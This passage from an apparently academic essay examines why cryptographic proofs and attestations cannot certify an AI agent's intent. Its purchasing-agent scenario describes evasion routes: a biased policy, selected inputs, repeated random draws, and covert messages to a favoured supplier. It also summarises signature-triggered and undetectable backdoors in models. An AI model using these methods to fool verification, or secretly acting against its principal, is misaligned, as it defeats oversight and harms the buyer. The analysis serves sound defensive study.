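*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) fills one of these gaps by combining the proof, the proposed action and an identifier for the exact policy in a single certificate. But no proof made before the action can solve the problem in the last row. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest adding attestations or receipts when the agent acts. They also point out that if one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's proof doesn't show that it stayed within the first agent's authority.

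Other systems cover whole programs. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine to prove that an agent ran the program it had committed to. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an enclave to attest that a public safety filter checked a private agent's reply, and responses take 25 to 38 percent longer. However, one filter in the tests caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study the public filter to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise the attestation as a proof of safety.

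*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) describes a way to settle contracts while keeping their terms private. A buyer and a seller translate their contract into a program, sign it, and put a commitment to it on a blockchain along with the money. An evaluator later sends data about the delivery to an enclave, which runs the program and outputs a compliance ratio. If the contract is worth 100 and the ratio is 0.9, the seller gets 90 and the buyer gets 10 back.

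The zero-knowledge proof covers only part of this process. It shows that the prover knows the contract behind one of the commitments on the blockchain. The circuit steps that Liu and Green list don't recalculate the ratio or check a signature on it. So the payment is correct only if the evaluator supplies true data, the enclave works and its result reaches the blockchain unchanged. In their example of a rental deposit, the landlord supplies the inspection report, and the program can't check whether a scratch was there before the tenant moved in. If the tenant disputes the report, an arbitrator has to decide.

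### A purchasing agent whose proofs are all valid

Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a developer that secretly owns shares in Birch, one of the suppliers. Under its policy, the agent adds 1 to each quoted price for every day of delivery time and picks the supplier with the lowest total. Ash quotes 90 with delivery in 12 days, for a total of 102. Birch quotes 96 with delivery in 5 days, for a total of 101, and gets the order.

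The agent proves that the price is below the limit of 100, that the developer fixed the policy before the quotes arrived, that this policy selected Birch, and that it ignores suppliers' names. These proofs don't show that the agent is working in the manufacturer's interest, though the manufacturer might conclude that it is. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a commitment to a request doesn't reveal an agent's intent. The developer can favour Birch in several ways while every proof remains valid.

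**Choosing the policy for a hidden purpose.** A day's delay costs the manufacturer only 0.5. With that charge, Ash's total would be 96 and Birch's 98.5, so the manufacturer loses 2.5 on this order by choosing Birch. The developer set the charge at 1 because it knew that Birch has a warehouse nearby. It knew this long before the quotes arrived, so fixing the policy early doesn't prevent the problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar limit in the public sector. An attestation can show how a system evaluated an application, but whether the system discriminates depends on its training data and scoring rules.

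A hidden policy makes this harder to notice. Canetti and colleagues say their method can hide even the designer's goal, such as maximising revenue or everyone's welfare. The manufacturer could demand a proof that the charge is at most 0.5, but only if it knows the policy contains such a charge.

**Selecting the inputs.** Suppose the manufacturer has the charge corrected to 0.5, so Ash should now win. The agent can ask Cedar for a quote instead of Ash. Cedar quotes 97 with delivery in 10 days, for a total of 102. Birch wins with 98.5, and all the quotes carry genuine signatures. To prevent this, suppliers could post commitments to their quotes on a public list, and the agent would have to prove that it considered every entry. Ash could then check that its commitment is on the list.

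**Running the policy many times.** Suppose the policy draws lots when two totals are within 5 of each other, so that the manufacturer doesn't depend on one supplier. Ash and Birch now have equal chances. If an agent that prefers Birch can draw ten times in private and show only the result it likes, Birch wins 99.9 percent of the time. Kroll and colleagues warn that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Someone other than the agent therefore has to supply the random number, as Sable's customers do for an AI model's replies. The manufacturer should also allow only one request per purchase. Otherwise, even if each request is single-use, the agent can open a new one whenever it dislikes the draw.

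**Acting outside the proved channel.** Suppose Birch plans to quote 88 in the next round, for a total of 90.5. The agent privately tells Birch that Ash's total is 96. Birch raises its quote to 93 and still wins, with a total of 95.5, so the manufacturer pays 5 more. The proof covers the choice between the quotes but not the message that changed one of them. Proofs of an agent's tool calls, such as zkAgent's, don't help if the message never appears in the record they cover. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to run the agent in an environment where it can't send messages without permission.

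### When the policy is a neural network

A formula with a charge for delivery time is easy to read. Suppose the developer replaces it with a neural network that scores the quotes. A proof of inference, such as FlashProve's, can show that the committed network produced the scores, but it is hard to tell from the weights what the network favours.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can exploit this. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well in every test, but the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the loan amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants. Similarly, a price of 96.37 instead of 96 might win Birch an order.

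One of their constructions works with any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some manipulated inputs doesn't help them find others. This guarantee doesn't apply to an inspector who can read the weights and might find the signature check.

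Another type of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling these numbers from honest ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't extend to large language models, but it shows that inspecting a model can't always reveal a backdoor.

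*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples can't hide it this well. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers, both of which a developer controls when it trains its own model.

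The manufacturer could instead demand a proof that the developer trained the model correctly with random numbers the two generated together. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only if the manufacturer can specify the algorithm and the data, and a manufacturer that hires a developer for its expertise usually can't. Adding random noise to the quotes might disrupt a trigger, but only if the manufacturer knows roughly how large the manipulations can be.

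### When conduct is enough

One could object that the manufacturer doesn't need to know the developer's intentions. If it can read the formula, it can correct the charge for delivery time. If the calculation also includes every quote and runs only once per purchase, and the agent can't do anything else, then the developer's shares in Birch no longer matter. People rely on this kind of assurance all the time. For example, a buyer who gets the right goods at the agreed price has little reason to ask why the seller was honest.

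Game theory supports this view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

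Tennenholtz (2004) studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both get 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair is called a program equilibrium. It works even if one player is generous and the other purely selfish, because only the text of the programs matters. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

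Requiring identical programs is fragile, since adding a comment to one makes both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a less fragile program. With a small probability, say 0.1, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other, but the chain ends after ten runs on average, and they always cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 2.

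The theory assumes away most of the problems with the purchasing agent. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the programs' outputs determine what the players do by definition, so nobody can submit one program and act on another. Outside the theory, a commitment and a proof that *a* = *P*(*x*) can provide some of this assurance if the agent then carries out *a*.

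The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only two possible actions, and both players know them in advance. The objection is convincing for tasks that are nearly as limited, such as choosing the cheapest of ten sealed quotes. A general-purpose agent that can write emails, find new suppliers and renegotiate contracts will face situations that its policy doesn't mention or covers only vaguely. The manufacturer then has to predict what the agent will do, which is easier if it knows what the agent and its developer are aiming for.

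### Could intent become a provable property of the weights?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal values. Suppose they found an exact calculation D that takes a network's weights W and outputs 1 only if the network has no hidden preference for a supplier. The developer could then prove that D(W) = 1 for the weights it committed to, without revealing them. A calculation that also took the network's internal values as input could check for such a preference while the network scored a particular quote. The proof might take a lot of computation for a large model, but it wouldn't require a new kind of cryptography.

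Finding D is difficult. A pattern that reveals hidden preferences in a few test models may not do so in a new one, and a proof would confirm only that the pattern is absent. A developer that knows D could also train its network until D outputs 1 while the network still favours Birch. An auditor could reduce this risk by choosing D after the developer commits to the weights, but once the auditor reveals D, the developer can train its next model to pass.

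The result on undetectable backdoors sets a firmer limit. If no efficient test can distinguish a clean network from one with a backdoor, D can't accept the clean one and reject the other. It could reject both and accept only networks that come with extra evidence, such as a proof that the developer didn't choose the random numbers used in training, but this would exclude many harmless models.

Even a perfect D would apply only to the network. A network with no preference for Birch will still choose Birch if the developer never shows it Ash's quote.
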